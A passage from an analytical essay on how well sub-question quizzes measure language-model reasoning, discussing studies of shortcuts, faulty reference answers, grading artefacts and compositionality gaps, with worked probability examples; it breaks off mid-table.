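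Kearns therefore built a version in which size influences the abilities, and the abilities influence the scores along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. This version had three sizeable factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. Roughly, one covered simple counting and parsing, another reasoning steps and common sense, and the third keeping track of changes over many steps. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion and that the new version gives better estimates of what models can do.

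The results support only part of this. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve apparently broke up the dominant factor, and adding size barely changed the split. When Kearns used the abilities to predict scores on a task left out of the analysis, the average error was lower than with an existing method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.64).

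Still, model size can make a quiz look more valid than it is. If quiz scores and expert grades each correlate at 0.7 with model size, they will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other even if nothing else connects them. An evaluator who finds that a quiz ranks models much as experts do should also check whether a trivia test matches the experts' ranking just as closely. Comparing models of similar size would also help.

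### Five conditions

An evaluator who infers sound reasoning from correct checkpoint answers relies on at least five conditions. For each condition, the table gives one way it can fail, usually illustrated with the dice problem, and a test that would expose the failure.

| Condition | How it can fail | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answers are right | The key has 24/36 where it should have 25/36, so a correct model loses the mark | A second expert solves the questions without the key, and rechecks any question where strong models agree with each other but not with the key |
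| The questions cover the steps and the links between them | The adding model passes both questions but doesn't see how they solve the problem | Show the model only the parent problem and ask which quantities it would work out, and which depend on which |
| Shortcuts don't lead to a pass | One question contains the answer to another, and the model copies it | Ask each question separately with new numbers, then again with a necessary fact left out |
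| Other valid routes cost nothing | The counting model fails although its solution is valid | Collect solutions that experts consider sound, and see whether the quiz fails some routes more than others |
| The model uses the same abilities on the whole problem | A model can calculate 25/36 when asked, but recalls 11/36 from memory when it sees the full puzzle | Change an intermediate result in the model's working and see whether the final answer follows |

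Wrong reference answers distort quiz scores more than ordinary test scores, because each parent problem needs several reference answers. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong and the errors are independent, only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of five-question quizzes have a fully correct key. A flawless model would fail the other 23% if passing requires every answer to match the key. Nwadike and colleagues point to audits in which correcting faulty questions and keys changed models' scores and sometimes their ranking.

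Shortcuts include copying, lucky guesses and familiarity with a type of problem. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason its way through the next problem, while the second can follow a familiar pattern even if it hasn't seen that exact problem. Familiarity is probably a greater danger for sub-questions than for parent problems, because even a new research problem often contains small calculations that are standard exercises and appear many times in a model's training text.

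Some of the tests in the table take little work. Removing a necessary fact from the question requires only one more run, and a model that still gives the expected answer can't have worked it out from the question. Testing for other routes to the answer takes more work because experts have to read solutions, though a sample is enough.

### Answering the steps and linking them

One study examines coverage directly. MuSiQue is a collection of questions that each require two to four facts from a set of paragraphs. For example, a question like "In which country was the director of this film born?" has two sub-questions: "Who directed the film?" and "Where was that person born?" Every question in MuSiQue comes with a reference decomposition, which lists the sub-questions and shows which ones depend on the answers to others.

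*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) tested nine models on 2,417 of these questions in three settings. In the easiest, a model received the sub-questions with their answers and only had to draw arrows from each sub-question to those that depend on it. In the middle setting, it received the sub-questions without answers and had to answer them, name the paragraphs it relied on, and draw the arrows. In the hardest, it received only the parent problem and the paragraphs, and had to write the sub-questions itself.

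The table shows the middle setting. The link score combines the share of the model's arrows that are correct with the share of the reference arrows that it drew. The answer score measures how much the wording of the model's answers overlaps with that of the reference answers. Both scores run from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues tagged the errors in each response, and the last column adds up the responses with no errors, errors only in the paragraphs, or errors only in the links.

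| Model | Links | Answers (word overlap) | Questions with no answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.991 | 0.697 | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.985 | 0.674 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 0.981 | 0.468 | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 0.973 | 0.579 | 52% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.970 | 0.419 | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.970 | 0.504 | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 0.465 | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.909 | 0.625 | 50% |
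| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.386 | 13% |

GPT-5 ranks third at linking steps and sixth at answering them, while Llama-3.1-70B, a much older model, ranks eighth at linking and third at answering. Liu and colleagues conclude that these are separate skills, and that a model can be strong in one and weak in the other. If so, a quiz made only of sub-questions would rank these two models in the wrong order on how well they link steps.

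But the scoring method may explain part of the result. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model writes "Paris, capital of France". Only one of the four words matches, so the answer scores 0.4 although it is right. The instructions that Liu and colleagues print for this setting don't ask for short answers, so a wordy model would lose marks even when its answers are correct.

The error tags suggest that this happened. GPT-5 had no answer error in 56% of questions, compared with 50% for Llama-3.1-70B, yet Llama-3.1-70B scored higher on word overlap. If right answers earned full marks, GPT-5's overlap score could hardly be below 0.56, but it is 0.468. The two measures also rank the three Qwen3 models without reasoning in opposite orders. From the smallest model to the largest, the overlap score falls from 0.504 to 0.465 to 0.419, while the share of questions without an answer error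 rises from 36% to 43% to 46%.

Liu and colleagues also tested models that had to give short answers. When Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B received the sub-questions and answered the parent problem, their overlap scores were almost equal, at 0.653 and 0.659, compared with 0.419 and 0.625 in the middle setting. On a second collection of questions, the gap between scores of 0.691 and 0.859 also disappeared when answers had to be short.

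Wordiness probably accounts for much of GPT-5's apparent weakness at answering, but the evidence is not conclusive. Liu and colleagues did not test whether wordiness explains the gap, and they don't say how close an answer had to be to count as correct. The short-answer scores cover only the final answer, not the steps. The table of error tags lists the OpenAI model as "GPT-5 Chat", which might be a different version.

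It can't explain Llama-3.1-70B's weakness at linking. When the answers were supplied and only the arrows counted, Llama scored 0.899 and GPT-5 scored 0.986. In 19% of questions, Llama replaced a necessary link with an arrow that skipped a step, often straight to the final question. This depended partly on the prompt. With a different example of the output format, Llama drew every link correctly on 87% of questions, up from 78%. So the two skills do seem to be separate, though the gap between them is smaller than the published scores imply.

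Drawing arrows between given steps is also easier than finding the steps. In the hardest setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 97% of the reference steps on two-step questions and 92% on four-step questions. Llama-3.1-70B's share fell from 92% to 59%, and it wrote about one step too few on average on the four-step questions. A quiz that supplies the steps would not detect this weakness. Models stronger than these nine have since appeared and may find such questions easy, but the same gap could occur on harder problems.

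The hardest setting also shows how difficult it is to score other routes fairly. To decide whether a model had found a reference step, Liu and colleagues used a program that checks whether two sub-questions are similar in meaning. It matched 84% of the reference steps on average across the nine models. Two other programs, using the same threshold on the same responses, matched 62% and 52%. The order of the models hardly changed, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the percentages. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that some questions have several valid decompositions, and a model that uses an unusual one would lose marks whichever program did the matching.

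Answering supplied sub-questions may also be a different task from reasoning through the whole problem, so a model's accuracy with somebody else's steps is an uncertain guide to its accuracy with its own. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-70B either reasoned about the parent problem in its own words or answered the reference sub-questions one at a time, with a program passing its answers along. It got about 61% of two-step questions right either way. The sub-questions helped on three-step questions (59% against 55%) but hurt on four-step questions (39% against 50%), perhaps because early mistakes spread.

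### How much a pass tells the evaluator

Few quizzes will meet all five conditions perfectly, so the evaluator needs to know how strongly a pass indicates a sound solution, meaning one whose written argument is valid. This depends on the share of solutions that are sound, the pass rate for sound solutions, and the pass rate for unsound ones.

Suppose a model has written solutions to 100 parent problems, and 60 of them are sound. The model passes the quiz for 54 (90%) of the problems with sound solutions and 12 (30%) of the 40 with unsound solutions. Of the 66 problems for which it passes, 54, or 82%, have sound solutions.

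Now suppose the problems are harder and only 30 solutions are sound, while the two pass rates stay the same.

| Sound solutions | Sound and pass | Unsound and pass | Chance that a pass means a sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 54 | 12 | 54/66 = 82% |
| 30 of 100 | 27 | 21 | 27/48 = 56% |

The quiz is as good as before, but a pass now indicates sound reasoning only slightly more than half the time. These inputs are illustrative and don't come from a study, but for any quiz with fixed pass rates, a pass is least reliable on the problems that models find hardest, which are often the ones evaluators care about most.

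Wrong reference answers and unfairness to other routes make sound solutions fail, while shortcuts and missing links let unsound ones pass. On the harder problems, fixing every fault that makes sound solutions fail would raise their pass rate from 90% to 100%, and a pass would then mean a sound solution 30/51 = 59% of the time. Reducing the pass rate for unsound solutions from 30% to 10% instead would make that 27/34 = 79%. An evaluator who wants to trust a pass should therefore work on shortcuts and missing links before correcting the reference answers.

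The pass rates may also differ between models, and then the quiz can rank them wrongly. Suppose the model with 60 sound solutions and 66 passes is compared with one that has only 50 sound solutions but knows the standard calculations very well. The second model passes the quiz for 90% of its sound solutions, like the first, but also for 60% of its 50 unsound ones. It gets 45 + 30 = 75 passes and outscores the first model, even though it reasons less well. The evaluator can't detect this from the quiz results. Experts have to grade a sample of each model's solutions, including some for problems where the model failed the quiz, without knowing which those are.

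## When a model solves the whole problem, can it answer the parts?

The guessing model and the counting model both solved the dice problem but failed its first sub-question. Real models often do the same. Since 2020, researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly with questions that take two facts to answer, and several concluded that the models were reaching right answers without the intended reasoning. The percentages from before 2025 are out of date because they describe systems far weaker than current ones. They were also hard to interpret, for a reason that still applies. A model can fail a sub-question because it guessed the final answer, because it solved the problem by a different valid method, or because the sub-questions were flawed.

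### Two-step questions that need only one step

HotpotQA is a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, most of them meant to require two paragraphs. One question is which government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. A reader is supposed to learn from a paragraph about the film that the actress was Shirley Temple, and then from a paragraph about her that she became Chief of Protocol of the United States. The test also supplies eight irrelevant paragraphs, but none of them is about another actress with a government position, so a reader can ignore the film and still find the answer.

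*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) measured how common this is. Its system read each paragraph separately and could not combine information from two, but it still got a word-overlap score of 67 out of 100, when the best systems of the time scored about 70. On 200 questions, graduate students scored 87 with all ten paragraphs, and a different group scored 82 without one of the two supposedly necessary paragraphs.

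Min and colleagues also sorted by hand 100 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared name. Only 27 needed both steps. In 35, the right paragraph was easy to pick out because the irrelevant ones were poor distractors, as in the *Kiss and Tell* question. Another 26 contained more clues than a reader needs, 8 had only one step, and 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers. So a model can answer most of these questions without the answer to the first sub-question, and getting that sub-question wrong does not show that its answer to the whole question was lucky.

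The shortcut became less useful when Min and colleagues replaced the irrelevant paragraphs with ones more likely to mislead their system. The system's score fell from 67 to 47. After training on the new kind of paragraph, it scored 60, although it still could not combine two paragraphs.

### Right answers with failed steps

In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) asked the systems the sub-questions directly. They used a program to split HotpotQA questions into two sub-questions each, and annotators checked and corrected 1,000 of the results. One parent question was in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. A system correctly answered 1999, but when asked which film that was, it chose *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

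The table shows how often three leading systems of the time failed at least one of the two parts.

| System | Parent right, exact grading | Parent right, lenient grading | Parent wrong, exact grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 60% | 49% | 88% |
| DecompRC | 50% | 38% | 92% |
| CogQA | 50% | 39% | 92% |

Lenient grading, which accepts, for example, "1986 to 2013" where the reference answer is "from 1986 to 2013", by itself removed 11 or 12 percentage points of apparent failure. Tang and colleagues attribute the rest to pattern matching, in which the system finds a passage that resembles the second half of the question and takes the answer from there without identifying the film. The results of Min and colleagues make this explanation plausible.

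Word matching doesn't fully explain these failures, though. The second sub-question has the same answer as the parent, and its wording already includes the result of the first step. Yet under exact grading, the systems got it wrong for 16% to 30% of the parents they had answered correctly. A system that can pick out 1999 by matching words should also be able to do so when the question names *End of Days*. The systems may have been worse at short questions than at the long ones that make up HotpotQA.

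The same pattern appeared with questions about images. *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020) collected 238,000 sub-questions about what is visible in a picture. For the parent question "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?", one sub-question is whether the bananas are mostly green or yellow. When Pythia, a leading system of 2018, answered the parent question correctly, it got 28% of the sub-questions wrong, compared with 42% when it answered the parent incorrectly. In 9% of the cases where it answered the parent correctly, it got every sub-question wrong.

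Selvaraju and colleagues checked their sub-questions more carefully than most. Workers who were given the answers to the sub-questions but not the picture could answer 89% of the parent questions, compared with 52% when they had neither. This shows that the sub-questions are sufficient for answering the parent. Selvaraju and colleagues did not test whether they are necessary, because workers would have had to think of every possible way to reach the answer. But necessity is what matters here, because a model can fail an unnecessary sub-question and still have a good reason for its answer to the parent. For example, it might judge the banana by its black spots.

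Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, examined which step mattered more for UnifiedQA, which answered from memory, and RAG, which received passages containing the answers. Both models answered the parent questions about as accurately as the first steps. If they had worked through both steps, mistakes should have added up and made the parent questions clearly harder than either step. UnifiedQA got 33% of the parent questions right, 33% of the first steps and 49% of the second steps. RAG got 60%, 59% and 65%.

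Success on the parent followed success on the last step most closely:

| Sub-questions answered correctly | UnifiedQA: parent also right | RAG: parent also right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 85% | 88% |
| Only the last | 46% | 75% |

Some of this link comes from the design, since the last sub-question again has the same answer as the parent question. Jiang and colleagues' examples show two ways a model can get the parent right while getting the first sub-question wrong. One parent question asked for the stadium of the team that won the 2006 NFC championship in American football. The model correctly named CenturyLink Field but gave the team as the Indianapolis Colts instead of the Seattle Seahawks, so it seems to have taken a shortcut. The other asked about a French leader whose term began after 1979 and who was in office in 2012. The first sub-question required two names, Sarkozy and Hollande.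 The model gave only Sarkozy, which was wrong for the sub-question but enough to answer the parent.

### When people fail the parts too

None of these studies tested people on their sub-questions, so they cannot show how often a competent reasoner would get one wrong. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2023) did include people.

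Kawabata and Sugawara took their parent problems from ReClor, a set of multiple-choice questions from graduate admission exams. Each problem has a short argument and four options. For 1,200 of these problems, crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test wrote one sentence per option explaining why it is right or wrong. Other workers then tried to match each explanation to its option, and Kawabata and Sugawara dropped any explanation matched to the wrong one.

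InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, then wrote a question for each option. For example, the sub-question for the wrong option "It confuses probability and certainty" is what evidence there is that the argument is free of this mistake. The answer options are the explanations, with "None of the above choices" in place of any explanation that was dropped. Three workers tried each sub-question, and Kawabata and Sugawara generally kept it only if at least two answered correctly. This left 3,003 sub-questions for 943 parent problems, or about three each.

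The models in the table saw five example questions from ReClor before answering. The last two columns show how often a model got the parent and all its sub-questions right, as a share of all parents and as a share of the parents it solved.

| | Parent | Why the right option is right | Why a wrong option is wrong | All right, of all parents | All right, of solved parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
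| LLaMA 2 70B | 80.3% | 90.0% | 49.4% | 17.7% | 21.8% |
| InstructGPT | 71.8% | 88.4% | 57.1% | 18.2% | 25.1% |
| Flan-UL2 | 58.5% | 88.0% | 57.6% | 16.9% | 28.8% |
| People | 91.5% | 93.0% | 78.9% | 52.9% | 57.8% |

The best model's 18.2% is less damning when compared with the human results in the bottom row. People got everything right on only 52.9% of the problems. Even on the problems they solved, they failed at least one part 42% of the time, although other workers had already screened the sub-questions. The human figures come from a majority vote of three workers on each question, so a single person would probably have done worse. Careful readers probably often miss a sub-question for reasons that have little to do with how they solved the parent problem, rather than because they solved it without reasoning. The same must be true of some of the models' failures.

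Much of the low consistency also comes from requiring several hard questions to all be answered correctly. People answered 82.6% of the sub-questions correctly, and each parent had 3.18 on average. If their mistakes were independent, they would get all of a parent's sub-questions right about 0.826^3.18 ≈ 54% of the time, close to the 57.8% observed on solved parents. For InstructGPT, which answered 65.3% correctly, the same calculation gives 26%, and the observed figure is 25.1%. These consistency figures are roughly what we would expect if solving the parent had nothing to do with answering its parts. InstructGPT was no better at the sub-questions of parents it had solved (64.1%) than at sub-questions in general. If the sub-questions measured the reasoning behind its parent answers, it should have done better on those of solved parents.

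There is still a gap between the models and people, almost entirely on sub-questions about wrong options. Kawabata and Sugawara suspected that the negative wording of those sub-questions might be the cause, so they removed the sub-question and had InstructGPT pick the explanation that belonged to a given option. It chose correctly for 89.7% of right options and 31.5% of wrong ones; guessing would give 25%. They conclude that models can choose the right answer without fully understanding why the other options are wrong.

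That seems a fair description of these models, but it doesn't make their answers to the parent questions unsound. A reader with a decisive reason to choose one option doesn't need to refute the other three. In a further experiment, adding the explanation for the right option to the prompt raised InstructGPT's accuracy on the parent questions from 72.2% to 91.4%, while adding the explanations for the wrong options lowered it to 66.0%. Kawabata and Sugawara infer that the model cannot use explanations for the wrong options. It may also be that the model never refuted wrong options in reaching its answers.

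The sub-questions also have faults. Kawabata and Sugawara compared 50 of the workers' explanations with ones by InstructGPT and found 5 of the workers' unsatisfactory. Removing the argument from the prompt lowered accuracy on the sub-questions by only about four points when the prompt included no examples, and not at all when it included five. A model can therefore get much of its score by matching each question to a plausible explanation, without reading the argument.

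### Two documents in two languages

In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (January 2026), Meng, Mohammed and Monz built a stricter set of questions by taking questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and discarding every one that their models could answer with a necessary document missing. GPT-4o-mini then translated the rest from English into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. A model might get a question in Chinese, a document about *Kiss and Tell* in French, and a document about Shirley Temple in Arabic.

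They tested four open models on the whole questions but only Gemma-3-27B on the sub-questions. The sub-questions came from the HotpotQA questions that Tang and colleagues had split. For the parent questions that Gemma answered correctly, the table shows how often it failed the first step alone and how often it failed any step. "Mixed" means that at least one document was in a different language from the question.

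| Language of the question | First step only, one language | First step only, mixed | Any step, one language | Any step, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 12% | 12% | 16% |
| French | 19% | 23% | 19% | 26% |
| Russian | 12% | 15% | 14% | 21% |
| Arabic | 10% | 25% | 15% | 33% |
| Chinese | 16% | 33% | 20% | 39% |

The rate for English, 12%, is far below the 50% to 60% that Tang and colleagues found on questions from the same source. Gemma is a much stronger system, but it was also given only the two relevant documents, and the grading and question selection differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the model.

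Meng and colleagues also tested whether Gemma had used the first document in cases where it failed the first sub-question. They removed pieces of the text and measured how much less probable the right answer became. For questions in English, the first document accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined effect, usually a larger share than when Gemma got everything right. Gemma therefore seems to have used the first document even though it could not give the name that the sub-question asked for. They conclude that the model combines the documents, but not through the steps that the sub-questions test.

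A second experiment supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Adding unrelated documents between the two lowered Gemma's scores on these cases, and adding documents on a similar topic lowered them more. The drop itself is weak evidence, because Meng and colleagues had picked cases that Gemma got right, so almost any change to the prompt could only lower its scores. The difference between related and unrelated documents is better evidence.

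The high figures for Chinese and Arabic may be partly due to grading. The answer to the first step is usually a name. If the question is in Chinese and the document in English, the model may copy the name in Latin letters or transliterate it differently from the reference answer, and a program that matches text will reject it. For whole questions, Meng and colleagues found more answers in the wrong language when the documents were in mixed languages. The second step would be less affected, because its answer is also the answer to the whole question, which the program had already accepted. This fits the table, where only 3% to 8% of the right answers in mixed languages had a failed second step. Reading the rejected names would show how much of the 33% is due to spelling.

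Meng and colleagues also report the opposite failure. Of the parent questions that Gemma got wrong, up to 18% had two correctly answered sub-questions. The share was highest when the questions and documents were all in Chinese, and it was between 5% and 11% when languages were mixed. These are shares of wrong answers, so they can't be compared directly with the 33%, which is a share of right answers.

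### Separating the explanations

Suppose a model correctly answers "Chief of Protocol" but names the wrong actress when asked who played Corliss Archer. This could happen for at least six reasons.

The model may have taken a shortcut and looked for any actress with a government position, or it may have memorised the answer in training. It may have found another valid route, for example if the document about Temple also mentions the role. The sub-question may be faulty, or the program may have rejected a correct answer. The model may have used the step without being able to state it, as Meng and colleagues believe Gemma did. One of the two results may also be due to chance.

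Faulty sub-questions are easy to overlook because their wording often seems clear to the person who wrote them. In an example from *Operadic consistency* (2026), the parent question asks what mythology the birthplace of the sculptor Eutychides is part of. The model correctly answered "Greek mythology" and named the birthplace as Sicyon. The next sub-question asked what Sicyon is part of without specifying a mythology, and the model answered "Corinthia", the region where the city lies, which is true but counts as a failure.

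A few changes to the test would separate most of these explanations. The first three columns below show what should happen to the answer to the parent question, and the last shows what should happen to the failed sub-question.

| Explanation | Remove both documents | Remove only the film's document | Add an actress with another government post | Reword the sub-question and grade it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
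| Shortcut | wrong | still right | often wrong | still wrong |
| Memorised answer | still right | still right | still right | still wrong |
| Another valid route | wrong | still right | still right | still wrong |
| Faulty sub-question or grading | wrong | wrong | still right | now right |
| Step used but not stated | wrong | wrong | still right | still wrong |

Meng and colleagues in effect applied the test in the second column before they began, by discarding questions that their models could answer with a document missing. This makes the first three explanations unlikely for most of their cases and leaves the last two. Only rewording and hand grading can tell those two apart. The evidence for shortcuts is much stronger for the systems of 2019 and 2020, because Min and colleagues ran versions of the tests in the second and third columns and got the results we would expect if the systems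 used shortcuts.

In *SOrT-ing VQA Models*, Dharur, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) trained Pythia to rely on similar internal features for a parent question and its sub-questions. Its consistency rose from 72% to 78%, but its accuracy fell by about one point. They suggest that the training made Pythia rely less on memorised biases. If so, these shortcuts had produced some of its earlier right answers, but the one-point loss could have other causes.

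An evaluator can test for chance by repeating both questions. If the model names the right actress in four runs out of five, the failure was a slip and is little evidence of how the model answered the parent question. If it gives "Chief of Protocol" in only one run out of five, the right answer was probably luck. Luck matters most for yes-or-no parent questions, such as the one about the banana, because a blind guess is right half the time. Repetition doesn't help when the evaluator has turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words, as Meng and colleagues did. The evaluator can then ask each question in several wordings instead.

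Mathematical problems usually have no documents to remove, but an evaluator can change the numbers instead, as with the eight-faced dice.

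## When a model can answer every part, can it solve the whole?

The adding model answers both dice sub-questions correctly but gets the dice problem wrong. In 2022, Press and colleagues called this kind of failure the "compositionality gap". They used questions that combine two facts, such as when the person who gave the "I have a dream" speech died. A model could know who gave the speech and when Martin Luther King died, but still get the combined question wrong. They found the gap in models with up to 175 billion parameters, and narrowed it by prompting a model to ask and answer its own follow-up questions before giving a final answer.

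Those models are long out of date, but researchers still report such gaps. Before attributing a gap to trouble combining steps, an evaluator needs to know how large a gap ordinary mistakes would produce.

### What ordinary mistakes produce

Suppose a problem has five steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, whether the step comes as a separate question or in the middle of a solution. If its mistakes are independent, it will solve the whole problem 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. The gap between 90% on the sub-questions and 59% on the parent problem arises because the model has five chances to make a mistake, but an evaluator might misread it as an inability to combine the steps.

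Counting only the problems where the model got all five sub-questions right doesn't fix this. The model answered those sub-questions in separate conversations, so it has to do all five steps again when it attempts the parent problem. It will fail 41% of the time, and the evaluator will find a composition gap of 41% in a model that has no difficulty combining steps.

The 41% is the most that ordinary mistakes could produce here, because it assumes that every problem is equally risky. Let *q* be the chance that the model gets all the steps of a given problem right in one go. The expected gap is then

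1 − (average of *q*²) / (average of *q*)

If *q* is 0.59 for every problem, the expected gap is 41%. If *q* is 0.95 for half of the problems and 0.23 for the other half, the average is still 0.59, but the expected gap falls to 19%. If the model always succeeds on the same 59% of problems and always fails on the rest, the expected gap is zero. The evaluator can tell which case applies by running each quiz several times.

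Subtracting the share of parent problems solved from the share of quizzes passed gives a different baseline. The model passes 59% of the quizzes and solves 59% of the problems, so the difference is zero. Random slips make the model pass the quiz and fail the problem exactly as often as they make it fail the quiz and solve the problem. Subtraction cancels these two kinds of disagreement, which is usually a fault but helps here.

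This works only if each result comes from a single attempt. If one success in eight attempts counts as a pass, a gap appears between the parts and the whole even when both get eight attempts. A model with a 30% chance on each of two steps would pass both sub-questions 89% of the time but solve the parent problem only 53% of the time. The model would show this 36-point gap even if it had no difficulty combining the steps.

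### Easy steps that models fail to join

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested for the gap using everyday problems that combine a commonsense choice with a single calculation. In one problem, someone is tidying a garage with 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers. All electrical items must go into a weatherproof cabinet, and the model has to work out how many items that is. The answer is 5. One sub-question leaves out the numbers and asks which items belong in the cabinet. The other names the drill, the cords and the leaf blower, and asks how many items there are in total.

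They tested 61 open models on 180 such problems and reported 16 of them in more detail. The averages below cover those 16.

| | Choice | Calculation | Both steps | Whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 88% | 90% | 80% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 96% | 90% | 73% |
| SimpleRL 32B | 96% | 98% | 94% | 67% |
| SimpleRL 8B | 69% | 79% | 57% | 25% |
| People | 84% | 89% | 79% | 83% |

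Alazraki and colleagues define the gap as the share of problems with both steps right minus the share of whole problems solved. The average gap is 80 − 51 = 29 percentage points. Each model answered each question once, so independent slips should produce a gap of about zero and can't explain the 29 points.

The subtraction also understates how often models got both steps right but failed the whole problem. Such cases made up 58% of failures on the whole problem among the six smaller models and 83% among the ten larger ones. They account for about 34 in every 100 problems, partly offset in the subtraction by about 6 that models solved despite missing a step. The gap is therefore about 43% of the problems with both steps right.

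As a group, people had no such gap. The 45 crowdworkers worked without calculators, and none of them saw both a whole problem and its parts. The 79% therefore combines two people's answers to the parts, and a third person attempted the whole. This comparison can't show whether any one person has a gap, but it shows that joining the steps doesn't make the problems confusing or much harder for people.

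The same models also had little gap on older questions whose two steps are of the same kind. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, the average gap was below one point. On Bamboogle, a set of two-fact questions by Press and colleagues, the models got both steps right 53% of the time and the whole question right 52% of the time. When they failed a Bamboogle question, they had usually failed at least one of its steps.

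It is less clear why the garage problem should be harder than its parts. It is longer than the first sub-question and contains numbers that are irrelevant to the choice. When Alazraki and colleagues put those numbers back into the first sub-question, average accuracy fell from 88% to 81%, so distraction explains some of the gap but not most of it. The wording of the sub-questions probably helps too. The first asks the model to choose, so it can't overlook that a choice is needed, and the second gives the result. But the prompt for the whole problem included two worked examples that made a choice before calculating. Prompting the models to ask themselves follow-up questions, as Press and colleagues had done, reduced the average gap only from 29 points to 27.

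Alazraki and colleagues also identified the neurons that most influenced each answer in two of the models. The neurons for the whole problem overlapped with those for the calculation by 39% in one model and 54% in the other, but with those for the choice by only 3% and 10%. They conclude that the models treat the whole problem as arithmetic and fail to use what they know about everyday things. However, the calculation question shares its answer and most of its wording with the whole problem, while the answer to the choice question is a list of items, so we would expect this pattern even in a model that combined the steps perfectly.

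Each answer was limited to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), which may have cut some reasoning models off. OpenThinker2, with 32 billion parameters, got only 62% of the choices right, fewer than some models a tenth of its size, and solved 15% of the whole problems. But the limit can't be the main cause of the gap, which averaged 27 points for the six models without special training in reasoning and 30 points for the ten with it. In a preliminary test, part of which used only 60 problems, models from OpenAI and Google solved between 28% and 72% of the whole problems. All of these figures date from 2025, and the problems may well be easy for the strongest models of late 2026.

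### Knowing both facts is not enough

Alazraki and colleagues suspect that models rarely meet such mixed problems in training. Nobody can check this directly for most models, because their developers don't publish the training text. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, got around this by writing the training text themselves.

They invented 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy, and attributes such as a birthday, a home city and an employer. They then trained small models from scratch on biographies of all these people. For some people, they could add text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The rest, the held-out people, appeared only in biographies that gave one fact at a time. They then trained the models to answer questions about part of the first group and tested them on everyone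 else. The models had to answer without writing any steps.

Without the added text, a model correctly answered 93% of single-fact questions about held-out people but 1% of two-fact questions. If its only errors were independent mistakes on each fact, it would have answered about 0.93 × 0.93 ≈ 86% of the two-fact questions correctly. Larger versions, with up to 774 million parameters, did no better.

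Adding combined facts to the training text helped only with the people those facts described. In the best of nine versions, the model correctly answered 76% of new two-fact questions about those people. For held-out people, the score never rose above 2%. In some versions, part of that failure occurred because the model could no longer recall many single facts about the held-out people. But in the best version, it still recalled 82% of their single facts and correctly answered only 1% of their two-fact questions.

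The form of the added text also mattered. Text that named the friend as a step toward the birthday left the first group's score at 2%, while text that left out the friend's name, as the test questions do, raised it to 54%. Scores on questions that joined three facts stayed at about 1% or 2% for everyone. The models seem to have learned particular combinations rather than a general way of combining facts. Karmim and colleagues interpret their results the same way.

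These models would therefore have scored nearly full marks on a quiz of single facts, even though they could not do the whole task at all. The finding doesn't carry over easily to models that write out their reasoning, because once a model has written that Zinedine's closest friend is Thierry, it only has to answer a single-fact question about Thierry.

### Adding help one level at a time

Models that do write out their reasoning can still fail a problem even when they can answer every part, and comparing their answers to the parts and the whole doesn't show why. The model may have failed to find the steps, made a mistake in one of them, or failed to use the results correctly. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these causes with OracleLadder, a method that gives models increasing amounts of help with the same problem.

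They used 354 competition-style mathematics problems from NuminaMath, a public collection. For each problem, GPT-5.4 Thinking read a reference solution and wrote a roadmap, a list of checkpoints with their answers. The roadmaps have 2.2 checkpoints on average and leave out the final step, because its answer is the answer to the parent problem.

A model first attempts each checkpoint alone, eight times, and one correct attempt is enough to pass. It then gets eight attempts at the parent problem with no help, eight with the roadmap, and eight with the roadmap and the correct answer to every checkpoint. A program grades everything. If a model passes every checkpoint, its result on the parent problem suggests where the trouble lies:

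- Solving it only with the roadmap suggests that the model could do the steps but hadn't found them.
- Solving it only with the roadmap and the answers suggests that the model went wrong while carrying out the steps.
- Failing at every level puts the problem in what Wang and colleagues call the composition gap.

Their composition gap is stricter than the usual one, because the model must fail even when given all the intermediate answers. Under the usual definition, which counts failures without help, the figures would be much higher. gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, passed every checkpoint on 306 problems but failed 165 of them (54%) without help. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figure is 86%.

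The table shows shares of all 354 problems. The two trained versions of Qwen3-8B-Base had extra training that rewarded correct answers. One was rewarded only for answers to whole problems, and the other was also rewarded for answers to checkpoints.

| Model | Passed every checkpoint | Solved the whole without help | Composition gap | Gap without suspected grading errors |
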